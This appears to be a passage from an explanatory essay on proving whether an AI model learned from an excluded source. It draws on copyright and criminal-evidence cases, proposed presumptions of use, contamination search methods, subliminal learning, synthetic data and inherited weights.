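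The fact that a work was available online is weaker evidence that a person encountered it than it may be for a model. In *Sheeran & Ors v Chokri & Ors* (2022), in the England and Wales High Court, two songwriters said that Ed Sheeran had taken a phrase in "Shape of You" from their song "Oh Why." Mr Justice Zacaroli pointed out that people upload tens of thousands of songs a day, so a song's presence online isn't enough to put the burden on the accused. Sheeran must actually have heard it. The judge found that he had not copied the phrase, deliberately or subconsciously.

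If a text was on a public website for years, that is much better evidence of access for a company that trains on a large web archive than for a human songwriter. The company may process billions of pages, while the songwriter hears a tiny fraction of what is online. The text's presence online still doesn't prove access, because the archive may have missed the page or filters may have removed it.

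Copyright disputes usually start because somebody noticed a resemblance. But a model can train on a novel and never produce a paragraph like it, which leaves the author with no similarity to show. And when an output does closely match the novel, the model may have learned the passage from a review or a quotation. The traditional inference from similarity to copying therefore works best for a model's outputs and rather badly for determining what was in its dataset.

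### The burden that moves and the burden that stays

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two parts. The burden of *production* is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point. The burden of *persuasion* determines who loses if the judge or jury finds the two sides equally convincing after hearing all the evidence. English lawyers call these the evidential burden and the legal burden.

In the Fourth Circuit case *Keeler Brass Co. v. Continental Brass Co.* (1988), for example, a furniture designer had shown a sketch of Keeler's furniture handle to Lynn Fouts, who designed for a competitor's sales agent, and asked him for something similar. Fouts's handle had similar outer dimensions and the same "Chinese key" motif. His access to the sketch and the similarities between the handles were enough to create a presumption of copying, which shifted the burden of production to the defendants.

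Fouts testified that he had not used Keeler's drawing, that he had relied on his experience of the market, and that the motif came from antiquity. The defendants also pointed out differences in the curves, the finger holes and the amount of ornament. This evidence met their burden of production. The trial judge weighed all the evidence, believed Fouts, and found that Keeler had not proved copying. The appeals court agreed and stressed that the burden of persuasion had stayed with Keeler throughout.

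It reasoned that independent creation is a denial of copying. A defendant normally has to prove a separate excuse, such as the claimant's permission, but doesn't have to disprove the claimant's allegation. Patry (2005) defends the same position and complains that courts endanger independent creation when they treat it as an excuse.

The Ninth Circuit's instructions put a heavier burden on the defendant. When the defendant has offered another explanation for the similarity, the judge is supposed to use a supplemental instruction. It first places the burden of proving copying on the claimant, but once the claimant has proved access and substantial similarity, the jury presumes copying, and the defendant has to prove that the similarities more likely than not have another cause. If a jury finds the defendant's explanation exactly as likely as copying, the defendant loses under this instruction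 but wins under the rule in *Keeler*. The judges in *Keeler* acknowledged that earlier Ninth Circuit decisions might place this burden on the defendant, and said they disagreed with those decisions if so.

Such ties are rare when an engineer can testify about how she worked. They may be common when the question is whether a model's trillions of words of training text included a 400-page manual and nobody kept a full record. It could matter a lot whether the case comes before a court in California or one in Virginia, which is in the Fourth Circuit. Elsewhere, the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit called the standard for copying "surprisingly muddled" in a 2012 case against Kanye West.

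In England, the person who alleges copying bears the legal burden of proving it. Showing similarity and access shifts only the evidential burden to the defendant, and a defendant who fails to meet that burden can still win. The Law Gazette reported a 2001 dispute in which an expert had found 21 similarities between two designs. The judge accepted that the defendant had not given a comprehensible account of how its design came about, but dismissed the claim.

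A false account of how a work was made puts a defendant at more risk than a poor one. In the House of Lords case *Designer Guild Ltd v Russell Williams (Textiles) Ltd (trading as Washington DC)* (2000), two fabrics had the same loosely painted stripes and scattered flowers. The defendant's designers testified that they had not known the earlier fabric. The trial judge disbelieved them and inferred copying partly from the similarities and partly from their false explanation of where the design came from. He also took into account that they had copied another competitor's design and denied it. If an AI company wrongly denies one use of a restricted source, a court is likely to be more sceptical of its next denial.

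Dated records are among the best answers to a presumption of copying. When Albert Packaging accused a competitor, Nampak, of copying a carton, the judge held that Nampak had had an opportunity to copy and that the cartons were very similar. Nampak won after producing earlier cartons of its own, including one from 2005, which showed that its line of development began before Albert's design existed (EIP, 2011).

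A designer can also copy a work without seeing it. MARQUES describes a 2014 case in which a fabric company had to show both that its designer never saw the claimant's fabric and that nobody had given her instructions detailed enough to amount to indirect copying. The judge had no good reason to reject the company's evidence, and the claim failed. Similarly, if a model's training data includes close descriptions of a text, a court might not be satisfied by a search that fails to find the text itself.

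A defendant can win without proving independence. A court that rules for an AI company may have found that the company did not use the work, or only that the claimant failed to prove that it did. Anyone who cites such a judgment as evidence that a model never trained on the work should check which the court found.

### George Harrison and the Bee Gees

A court can find that someone copied a work without knowing it, as the Southern District of New York did in *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1976). The owner of the Chiffons' "He's So Fine" claimed that George Harrison had taken its tune for "My Sweet Lord." The earlier song repeats one short phrase four times and then another four times. Harrison's song repeats the first phrase four times and the second three times, with a passage of about the same length in place of the fourth. Both songs add the same grace note (a brief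 ornamental note) in the second repetition of the second phrase. Harrison's own expert had never come across that sequence elsewhere.

Access was easy to establish because "He's So Fine" had been number one in the United States for five weeks and was also a hit in England. Harrison said he started the song in Copenhagen by playing two chords and singing "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna" over them, and that the tune took shape in a London studio with the singer Billy Preston. He could not remember where the crucial notes had come from.

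Judge Owen believed that Harrison had not copied deliberately, but still found infringement. He concluded that the combination had pleased Harrison because "his subconscious knew it already had worked" in a song he didn't consciously remember.

Like Harrison, engineers at an AI company may be sincere but wrong when they say that their model never trained on the manual. Their sincerity is weak evidence that the manual wasn't used, though it is good evidence that they didn't intend to use it. A model's account of its own training is weaker evidence than Harrison's testimony, because he could at least describe the dressing room and the recording session from memory, while a model has no memory of its training.

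English judges are more cautious about subconscious copying. According to the judgment in Sheeran's case, the evidential burden doesn't shift to the defendant in such cases, so the claimant has to prove that the composer was familiar with the earlier song and that it caused the resemblance. The court considers how memorable the earlier song is, what else influenced the composer, and how likely a coincidence would be. The judge, Zacaroli, noticed that the melodic shape of the disputed phrase, which uses the first four notes of a common scale, recurs throughout "Shape of You," so Sheeran had an obvious source for the phrase in his own song.

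The Bee Gees' case, in contrast to Harrison's, showed that a resemblance may not be enough without access. Ronald Selle, who played in a small band, wrote "Let It End" in a single day in 1975. He performed it two or three times around Chicago and sent it to eleven recording and publishing companies, of which eight returned it and three never replied. Three years later he heard "How Deep Is Your Love" and thought it was his song.

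Selle's expert, a music professor, found that 24 of the 34 notes in the first eight bars of Selle's tune matched the Bee Gees' tune in pitch and position. He testified that the songs could not have been written independently. Maurice Gibb of the Bee Gees heard part of Selle's tune and mistook it for his own. The jury found for Selle, but the trial judge set the verdict aside and the appeals court agreed.

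One reason was that Selle could only speculate about how the Bee Gees might have heard his song. Cudahy wrote that if a composer admits to keeping a song under lock and key, it would seem logically impossible to infer access from similarity. In the same way, the better the firm guarded its confidential manual, the harder it will be to persuade a court that a copy reached someone else's training data, unless the firm can identify a leak.

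The other reason was that Selle's expert rejected independent creation but did not say that copying was the only remaining explanation. Both songs might have drawn on an older one, or the Bee Gees might have drawn on their own earlier work. The defendants had prepared a tape comparing the two songs with Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, a Beatles song and earlier tunes by Barry Gibb. All of them had at least superficial similarities, and Selle's lawyer never asked the expert about the tape.

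Cudahy also explained that two works are much more likely to be connected if the second repeats a mistake or an unexpected departure from the normal pattern in the first. Such a similarity is more telling than a count of matching notes. Independent authors almost never make the same odd mistake, so $P(E \mid I)$ in Bayes' rule is tiny, which is also why a canary can reveal copying.

The Bee Gees also had a tape of themselves composing the song, which few defendants have. It missed the beginning, but it recorded how they gradually put notes and words together while a keyboard player followed their humming. Selle's side did not contradict their testimony about the tape, and it would have been hard to fake convincingly. A complete record of a training run might provide similar evidence for a model, but its steps are changes to billions of weights, which jurors could not follow as they could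 a song being composed.

In a footnote in *Selle*, Cudahy called it appropriate to demand more similarity when there is less evidence of access. The Ninth Circuit had a formal version of this trade-off, the "inverse ratio rule," but abandoned it in 2020 in a case about Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven." The judges thought that the rule favored the owners of popular works and that access meant less and less now that so much is available online. The trade-off makes sense for estimating whether somebody copied, because Bayes' rule multiplies the strength of the two kinds of evidence, so more of one can make up for less of the other. But courts had confused that question with the separate legal question of whether the defendant took enough protected material to infringe, where the trade-off doesn't apply.

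### NEC's control and Atari's source code

When the builder is known to have seen the original, the defense has to explain the similarity some other way. Intel accused the chipmaker NEC of copying the *microcode* in Intel's 8086 and 8088 chips. Microcode is the set of low-level instructions inside a processor that carry out each of its commands. NEC's engineer had studied Intel's microcode before he wrote NEC's. NEC argued that its chips had to run the same software on similar hardware, which left little choice about how to write the code, and it ran an experiment to support this explanation.

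To test the argument, another engineer wrote new microcode in a clean room. According to Tech Monitor, the engineer had the appropriate hardware but no access to either company's microcode. NEC claimed the result was very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. In February 1989, Judge William Gray ruled that microcode can be copyrighted but that Intel had failed to prove infringement. Smarter MSP, a trade blog, reports that the court found the clean-room code persuasive.

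Phoenix sold the BIOS that its isolated programmer wrote in a clean room, whereas NEC sold code by somebody who had seen the original. NEC used its isolated engineer's clean-room code only to estimate $P(E \mid I)$, how likely the similarity would be without copying. In the chemistry example, suppose that isolated chemists who are given the catalyst and asked to dry it arrive at the firm's temperatures half the time. If the judge starts at 10% as before, the model's answer now raises the judge's estimate that it trained on the manual to only about 18%, instead of 85%.

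The control relied on one engineer, which is a very small sample, and NEC had an interest in the result. Whoever sets up such an experiment can also influence it, for instance by supplying a specification so detailed that only one program fits it. Even a fair experiment shows only that the similarity could have arisen independently. NEC's engineer might still have copied a passage that he would have written in almost the same words anyway.

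Atari Games reflects less well on people who had seen the original. Patent Arcade's *Atari v. Nintendo* describes the program at issue, 10NES, as a lock and key. A chip in the Nintendo console ran the lock, each authorized cartridge contained a key, and the two had to exchange coded data before a game could start. Atari wanted to sell cartridges without Nintendo's permission. Its engineers monitored the signals between the chips and stripped chips layer by layer to read the code, but could not work out enough of it.

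In 1988 Atari's lawyer obtained the source code from the US Copyright Office, which kept a deposited copy. He had stated that Atari was being sued over the program and needed the copy for that case. No such lawsuit existed at the time. Atari then used the code to correct its own reading of the chip, and wrote a program called Rabbit that unlocked the console.

When Nintendo did sue, Atari argued that it had reverse engineered the lock. In 1992 the Federal Circuit, another appeals court, accepted that taking a program apart to understand its ideas can be lawful. But it held that this defense requires an authorized copy, and Atari had obtained the source code under false pretenses. The court upheld a temporary order that stopped Atari from using the program.

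Atari had done genuine laboratory work, but this didn't help its defense, because once Atari had the source code, nobody could tell which parts of its Rabbit program came from the laboratory. Rabbit also contained instructions that it did not need to unlock Nintendo's existing consoles. Atari said it had included them in case Nintendo later changed the lock. Unneeded details count against a defendant in much the same way as repeated errors, since the program's function doesn't explain them.

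An AI company could lose because of a similar mixture if it had licensed a textbook but also downloaded the firm's manual. Even if the model learned the drying method from the textbook, the company would need evidence showing which source the method came from. A court would also be less inclined to give the company the benefit of the doubt because it had copied the manual improperly.

### Trade secrets

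The firm with the manual would probably rely more on trade-secret law than on copyright, because it cares more about the method than the wording. Trade-secret law protects valuable confidential information against people who obtain it improperly or misuse it, but not against people who discover it for themselves. The main American statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from its definition of improper means.

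In these cases too, the burden of persuasion generally stays with the claimant. Patry's preferred authority on the burden of proof in copyright is a trade-secret case, *Moore v. Kulicke & Soffa* (2003). In the English case where Jacob made his remark about rational weighing, the claimants tried to shift the burden. They had licensed a product to Symphony, which later replaced it with a similar one, and they wanted Symphony to prove that it had not used their confidential information.

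They pointed out that the ingredients and quantities were similar and that Symphony wanted a seamless switch between the products. Symphony had also arrived at a working formula surprisingly quickly, without trial and error, and the judge had disbelieved its witnesses on several matters. Jacob did not think the comparison of the products came close to raising an inference of copying. Another judge, Lord Justice Buxton, saw little point in the analogy with copyright at all.

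Speed is worth considering because failed attempts are often the best evidence of independent work. A laboratory that found the drying method itself would probably have notebooks recording many ruined catalysts. A language model may give the right temperatures on the first request, but that isn't evidence of where it got them.

### When the prosecutor has to prove independence

American criminal law has a much stricter rule. Under the Fifth Amendment, people can refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them. But the government can compel them to testify if it grants them immunity, which means it may not use the testimony, or anything learned from it, against them. It can still prosecute them with other evidence.

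A problem similar to independent creation arises when a prosecutor hears a suspect confess under immunity, later finds a document that proves the crime, and claims that she would have found it anyway. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the prosecution must prove that its evidence comes from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony." The suspect only has to show that he testified under immunity.

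Careful prosecutors file the evidence they already have under seal with a court before the suspect testifies. If a witness statement was sealed on Monday, the suspect's testimony on Tuesday can't have influenced it. This works even if the prosecutors later hear all of the testimony, because nobody has to trust their memories or good intentions. It covers only the sealed evidence, so they need to explain separately any new leads they follow after Tuesday.

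The prosecution of Oliver North tested the rule severely. In 1987 North, a former member of the National Security Council staff, testified to Congress under immunity about secret arms sales to Iran and support for rebels in Nicaragua. The hearings were televised live. Lawrence Walsh, the independent prosecutor, had sealed evidence beforehand and tried to shield his staff from the coverage. A jury convicted North on three counts in 1989.

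The following year, a federal appeals court in Washington set the convictions aside. Walsh's staff had been fairly careful, but many of his witnesses had watched or read North's testimony. The court held that prosecutors use compelled testimony even if a witness only refreshes her memory with it or changes her account because of it. It ordered the trial judge to go through the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line.

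For each witness, the prosecution had to show either that the person had never encountered North's testimony or that prosecutors had "canned," or recorded, all of the person's evidence before the exposure. This proved too difficult. Walsh gave up the case after an important witness, the former national security adviser Robert McFarlane, said at a 1991 hearing that North's testimony had colored his own.

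In a later case, *United States v. Allen* (2017), another federal appeals court, in New York, held that a witness's general denial of influence is not enough to prove that his evidence is independent. British regulators had compelled two London bankers to testify about the manipulation of an interest rate. A former colleague read their testimony and then became a witness for American prosecutors. He said that it had not affected what he told them, but his story had changed after he read it. The court threw out the bankers' convictions.

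The judges in North's appeal asked for something very close to the claim of *no effect*, applied to each piece of evidence. By that standard, an AI company would have to show for each disputed answer that its model had never been exposed to the manual or anything derived from it, or that the model already gave the same answer before that exposure. Weights reliably dated to before the leak would serve as the sealed envelope. A general assurance that the manual made up a negligible share of the training data would not be enough.

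The rule is strict about what prosecutors have to show, but most courts require them to show independence only on the balance of probabilities. They lose cases like North's because exposed witnesses can't separate what they already knew from what they heard. If the rule were applied to AI, many innocent developers would therefore probably fail to satisfy it.

This is acceptable in criminal cases because the government chose to compel the testimony and a person's freedom is at stake. An AI company also chooses what it trains on, and in that respect it resembles the government more than the suspect. But a copyright owner stands to lose only money or control over a work, which hardly justifies a rule that so many innocent defendants would fail.

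### Presuming that a developer used the work

Some lawmakers have proposed an intermediate rule for AI, under which courts would presume that a developer used a work unless the developer shows otherwise. Proposals in France, the European Union and the United States differ mainly in what triggers the presumption. All three began as texts without legal force, and their wording and status may have changed since.

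The bill that French senators filed in December 2025 has the lowest threshold. It would presume that an AI system used a protected work if any indication from the system's development, deployment or output makes that use plausible. The developer could rebut the presumption with evidence. An author could therefore start with a passage that the model completes too accurately, without proving that her book was in the dataset.

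The European Parliament took up the idea in its 2026 resolution on copyright and generative AI. Under its proposal, a provider that fails to properly disclose what it trained on would be presumed to have used the protected works in question unless it proved otherwise. Such resolutions ask the European Commission to propose legislation and are not binding.

The TRAIN Act, a US bill that Senator Peter Welch introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would let copyright owners request a subpoena from the clerk of a federal court if they believe in good faith that a developer trained on their work. The developer would have to hand over copies of the training material or records that identify the owner's works in it. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the works, and the developer could try to rebut this.

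The best argument for such presumptions is that only the developer has the evidence. It can search its dataset for a book, and it decided which records to keep. If it can win by having no records, it has a reason not to keep any. American claimants can demand documents once a lawsuit is under way, but this is expensive, and they first need enough evidence to reach that stage. French procedure gives them less access to the other side's files.

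Courts traditionally infer copying from access to a work and similarity to it. This inference can miss copying during training, because a model may never produce output that resembles the work. A presumption based on plausible use or missing records would cover training even without such output.

The main objection to presuming that a developer used a restricted source is that an innocent developer may be unable to prove otherwise, because it is so hard to show that something was not in the training data. A small company that adapts another company's model may have no access to the original data, and the presumption could cover training that happened before the company existed.

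A low threshold would also let many false claims succeed. Suppose 1,000 authors sue a developer that used the books of 300 of them. Each author can point to something that makes use plausible, and the developer's records aren't good enough to rebut any of the claims. A presumption of use would then be right for 300 authors and wrong for 700. If the developer had used the books of 900 of them, the presumption would be right nine times out of ten. Jacob's "rational weighing" would support a presumption only in the second case, though a legislature might still accept more mistakes to make developers keep records.

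Developers also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, since their choice of data is part of what makes their models good. This objection supports having a court-appointed expert search the dataset in confidence more than it supports refusing any search. The expert could report whether the author's book was in the dataset without telling her what else it contained.

An author would gain less from a presumption of use than it might seem, because use is not necessarily infringement. An American developer who is presumed to have trained on a book can still argue that the training was fair use, and a European one can rely on the exceptions for text and data mining, which allow automated analysis of works under certain conditions. Neither an unrebutted presumption nor a failed lawsuit would show whether the model had in fact learned from the book.

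Whether developers could rebut the presumption depends largely on what evidence a court would accept. Honest developers with good records could do so at moderate cost if a properly supervised search for the book in a complete dataset were enough. Almost none could if they also had to rule out every summary, quotation and paraphrase. The TRAIN Act's approach is the easiest of the three to defend, because a developer can avoid the presumption by producing its records, whatever those records show. The author would still not know whether the records were complete and true.

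## By what routes can an excluded source still reach a model?

Suppose the chemistry company's records are complete and true, and it gives a court's expert its whole dataset. Even if the list of contents does not mention the firm's manual, the expert still has to search the data, because a list of websites and archives doesn't show what is on their pages. Even a perfect search would not rule out every route, because a model can learn from more than its dataset.

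### Four ways to search

In the simplest search, the expert indexes the whole dataset and looks for exact strings from the manual. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searches web-scale data this way to check whether test questions have leaked. It takes 50-character strings from a question, starting at each word in turn, and calculates the share that appears in the data. A question counts as clean if that share is below 20% and dirty if it is 80% or more. This kind of search reliably finds exact copies, but one changed character is enough to break a match.

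Searches for n-grams tolerate more editing, because they need only one short run of words to survive. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3, but somebody who changes every thirteenth word of the manual leaves no run that long. Very short runs can match too much. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a filter for malicious prompts, reports that an initial rule based on runs of four characters removed 92–96% of the candidate training data, so the developers replaced it.

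Near-duplicate hashing compares whole documents. It treats each document as a set of short word sequences and estimates how much two sets, $A$ and $B$, have in common:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Comparing every pair of documents directly would take too long. The usual method, MinHash, assigns each word sequence a pseudo-random number and keeps only the smallest in each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is exactly $J$, so a few hundred repetitions with different random numbers give a good estimate. This finds lightly edited copies of a document quickly, but it misses a page copied into a long document. If a page of the manual has 500 sequences and somebody pastes it into a report with 25,000, then $J$ is only 0.02, while a typical filter's threshold is 0.8.

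The last method searches by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and texts about similar things get vectors that point in nearly the same direction. The expert looks for texts that match in this way. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, applied this method to Olmo 3, a model with public training data. They looked for training examples that would teach a model to solve a particular test question, whatever the wording. Even among the closest matches, 15–40% did not meet that criterion, so they needed a second model to judge the candidates. They had the resources to search only 1% of the data from the main phase of training.

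They then tried published filters, including those for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the duplicates they had found. For problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, the best filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the filters together removed about 11%. For MBPP, a test of simple Python tasks, the combined filters removed 0.57%.

These duplicates may have been written independently. One MBPP task is to flatten a list that contains other lists, which thousands of programmers must have done without seeing the test. A search by meaning can find a forum post that describes the firm's drying method, but it can't show whether the writer learned it from the manual. The expert would need other evidence for that, such as the date of the post or the writer's job history.

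Sometimes people don't search all the data. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of 450 logic questions shared a 13-token run with the training data. The original check had skipped the collection that both the questions and the matching training text came from, because the researchers assumed they were using it only for testing. Similarly, Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle test, word for word, in a dataset for a late stage of Olmo 3's training. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

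### Models that complete deleted texts

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* measures how often a model can still recite a text that such a search misses. It uses counterfactual models trained from scratch, which is possible with small models.

Researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed 151,598 texts this way. They deleted every exact copy of these 50-token texts from the dataset, trained a new model on the rest, and repeated the test. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted texts.

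The surviving texts included a standard definition of dyslexia and a genealogy site's template, which appears on many pages with a different surname each time. The researchers searched the data for near-copies of a few of these texts and found some for each. A stricter filter, which deleted any passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the texts, reduced the share to about 1%. The remaining texts were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. But this filter deleted about 31% of the training data.

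So nearly all of the long matching passages came from training text in a form that the rule didn't count, not from chance. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-match experiment on another model and also found that many of the memorized texts were boilerplate, especially software licenses.

The second experiment shows a route that somebody could use on purpose. The researchers picked recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including a New York Times passage about the sprinter Noah Lyles and a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. They created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each text, none of which shared a long n-gram with the original. They then *fine-tuned* existing models (trained them a little further) on these copies.

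One kind of damage replaced different random tokens in each copy, so the copies together still contained the whole text. Even with half the tokens replaced, a model with only half a billion weights learned to complete Karpathy's post word for word. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also worked, because models split "THIS Is A stRing" into different tokens from "This is a string." Cutting a text into short pieces and surrounding them with random tokens mostly failed. Larger models generally did better on the same damaged copies.

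Any definition of membership based on overlap has a serious problem, because a developer can truthfully report that its training data shares no long n-gram with a text that its model recites. The researchers conclude that changing $n$ would not solve this, because overlap rules ignore how people made the data. Nobody can produce 2,000 damaged copies of a text without having the text, so the expert should also ask where the company's documents came from and who processed them.

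### Quotations, summaries and translations

People quote, summarize and translate texts far more often than they damage them to get them past a filter. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) points out that translation removes the shared words and keeps the meaning. One test of the prompt filter in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* uses malicious prompts that exist in Russian and in English translation. By the developers' measure, the Russian version had a 27.1% overlap with the training data and the English version only 0.07%, although the items were the same.

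Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much reworded material can help a model. They wrote new versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, changing only the surface details. They mixed four versions of each question into 10,000 ordinary training examples, to match the rate at which they had found such duplicates of MBPP tasks in real data. Three models trained on this mixture scored 13 to 17 percentage points higher on the original questions than the same models trained without the new versions.

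The models also gained 10 to 11 points on the other half of the test, whose questions nobody had reworded. They had apparently learned not only particular answers but also how to solve that type of problem. A summary of the manual could similarly teach a chemistry model to handle catalysts that the summary doesn't mention.

### Data that another model wrote

Developers increasingly train on *synthetic data*, which is data generated by another model. If that model was trained on the manual, the practice questions it writes about catalysts may contain the drying method. The company might not know this, as when the ordinary web pages in DeepSeek's training data turned out to include answers from OpenAI's models.

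Adobe's image generator Firefly is an early case. Adobe released it in 2023 as a "commercially safe" alternative to rivals such as Midjourney, which had collected pictures from across the internet. Adobe said it had trained Firefly mainly on Adobe Stock, its library of licensed images. In April 2024, Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* reported that the training data also included AI-generated images, some of them from those rivals. According to The Decoder, AI-generated images made up about 5% of the data.

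Midjourney images reportedly reached Adobe's Firefly model through Adobe Stock, where contributors had been selling AI-generated images. According to MarketBeat's *Adobe's Firefly image generator was reportedly trained on AI images from Midjourney* (2024), contributors had to label these images as AI-generated but did not have to name the generator. Adobe replied that every image submitted to the library goes through moderation. Moderation may keep out pictures of trademarks or famous characters, but it can't establish what the generator that made an image was trained on.

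Adobe could have licensed every image it used to train Firefly and still, through images generated by Midjourney, have trained it on the work of artists whom Midjourney never asked for permission. The Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet, quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024), thought that training on Midjourney images probably didn't make Firefly less safe for customers, but said it undermined the idea that Firefly was different from its competitors. The reports don't show how much those images changed what Firefly can draw.

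### Subliminal learning

The drying temperatures in a practice question are at least visible to someone who knows what to look for. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, explain the design:

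1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example.
2. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers, and discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a "student" on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher and never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

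The student often names the owl, but the rate depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. When they trained all the weights, the student named the cat 3% of the time. When they instead used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, the rate was 87% with the smallest add-on.

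*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is fragile and depends on LoRA. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the prompt began with the standard instruction used in training, but in only 12.9% without it. Feng and colleagues dispute the word "artifact." They found that students whose weights can all change also pick up the trait, but need far more data. Since developers have plenty of data, this is a reason not to dismiss the effect.

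Cloud and colleagues thought that the teacher and student had to start with the same weights. In their theory, training such a student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also pulls its weights toward the teacher's overall. Their attempts with unrelated models failed.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting point makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. They compared small models that differed in their initial weights, the order of their training data, or both. They trained control students on numbers from teachers without the preference, then counted how many of the other students had a stronger preference than every control.

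| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Ordinary prose can also pass a trait from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased unrelated texts, and a student model's preference for dolphins rose by 19 points after training on the paraphrases. The effect was almost as large when the texts contradicted the preference. The paper suggests that developers record which model wrote their data and test that model directly, because inspecting the text is not enough.

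These experiments are about preferences, though, and a liking for owls is much simpler to pass on than a 400-page manual. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) mentions earlier work that transferred a capability, but only that of predicting the outputs of a small random network. None of this shows that a model could learn drying temperatures from lists of unrelated numbers, and the firm should worry much more about practice questions that state the temperatures. But the experiments do mean that a company can't establish *no effect* by searching synthetic data for traces of the manual.

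### Inherited weights

Many companies download or license a finished model and fine-tune it on their own data, so their model starts with whatever the original learned from the earlier developer's data. The chemistry company could publish every document it used for fine-tuning and still have a model that learned from the manual.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can bring out text that was not in the fine-tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, using Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright. The models then reproduced long passages of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. When fine-tuned on machine-written stories instead, they reproduced almost no long passages. When fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami's novels, they reproduced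 text from books by more than 30 other authors, and the longest unbroken passages were at least 460 words.

The paper's finding that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book is less reliable. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the figure includes matches as short as five words, when the usual minimum is about 37, and that the summaries in the prompts may have given away some of the wording. The objection looks right, since 76.6% of the matched text in the experiments that tested models on other authors' books came from runs of five to nine words. But Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine and says it is well established that fine-tuning can bring out text from earlier training.

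Public disclosure may not reveal this route. The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a company that modifies an existing model has to report only the data it used for the modification. A reader would also need the original developer's summary and some proof of which weights the company started from.

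### Feedback from people or models that know the source

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on judgments of its answers. These come from human raters or from a *reward model*, which learns to predict what raters prefer. Suppose one of the company's raters used to work at the firm and remembers the manual. The chemistry model proposes several drying temperatures, and the rater gives the highest marks to those closest to the firm's. After enough ratings, the model recommends the firm's method, although the data contained no sentence from the manual.

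Tang and colleagues tested a version of this with a model as the judge. The student model wrote all the text, and a teacher model with a preference for bears supplied only the probability it would have given each possible next token. The preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including some from different families. These probabilities carry far more information than a rater's single mark per answer, so human feedback would presumably pass on a preference more slowly.

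An excluded model can influence another model by selecting its training data from existing answers. Feng and colleagues describe a method that starts with pairs of a better and a worse answer from an existing dataset, and keeps the pairs for which an instruction such as "You love owls" would most increase a model's preference for the better answer. A student trained on these pairs can pick up the bias, even though the biased model wrote none of them. The company should therefore ask which models filtered or ranked its data, as well as which ones wrote it.

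### Retrieval

A model can also use a source without learning from it. Many products let a model search the web or a customer's files and add what it finds to the prompt. If the manual is on a public website, the chemistry model may look up the drying temperatures and repeat them. That answer would not contradict the company's statement about training. The expert can check for this by switching off the search tools and asking again.

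For hazardous biology, it hardly matters whether a model learned an excluded source in training or retrieved it later. Retrieved text can also become training data if the developer saves conversations that contain it and trains the next model on them.

### What an exclusion claim has to cover

Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, a scheme for models trained with rights holders' consent, already covers some of these routes. It applies the same requirements to any third-party model a company builds on and to any model that generates its synthetic data. A full claim that a model did not learn from a source would have to cover:

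1. **Copies of the source**, with the rule for what counts as a match and the languages and file formats searched.
2. **Every dataset at every stage of training**, including practice problems and collections that staff believed they were using only for tests.
3. **Quotations, summaries and translations**, with a statement of how far the developer tried to remove them.
4. **Models that wrote, rewrote or selected training data**, and what those models had learned from.
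5. **The starting weights**, along with any other ready-made components. An image generator, for example, may combine three separately trained models.
6. **Human raters and reward models**, and whether they had access to the source.
7. **Search tools and stored documents** that the finished product can use, if the claim is about the product's answers as well as its training.

A developer who claims only non-membership can stop after the second item, but should state that limit, because most people who hear that a model "never learned from" a book will assume the claim covers much more.

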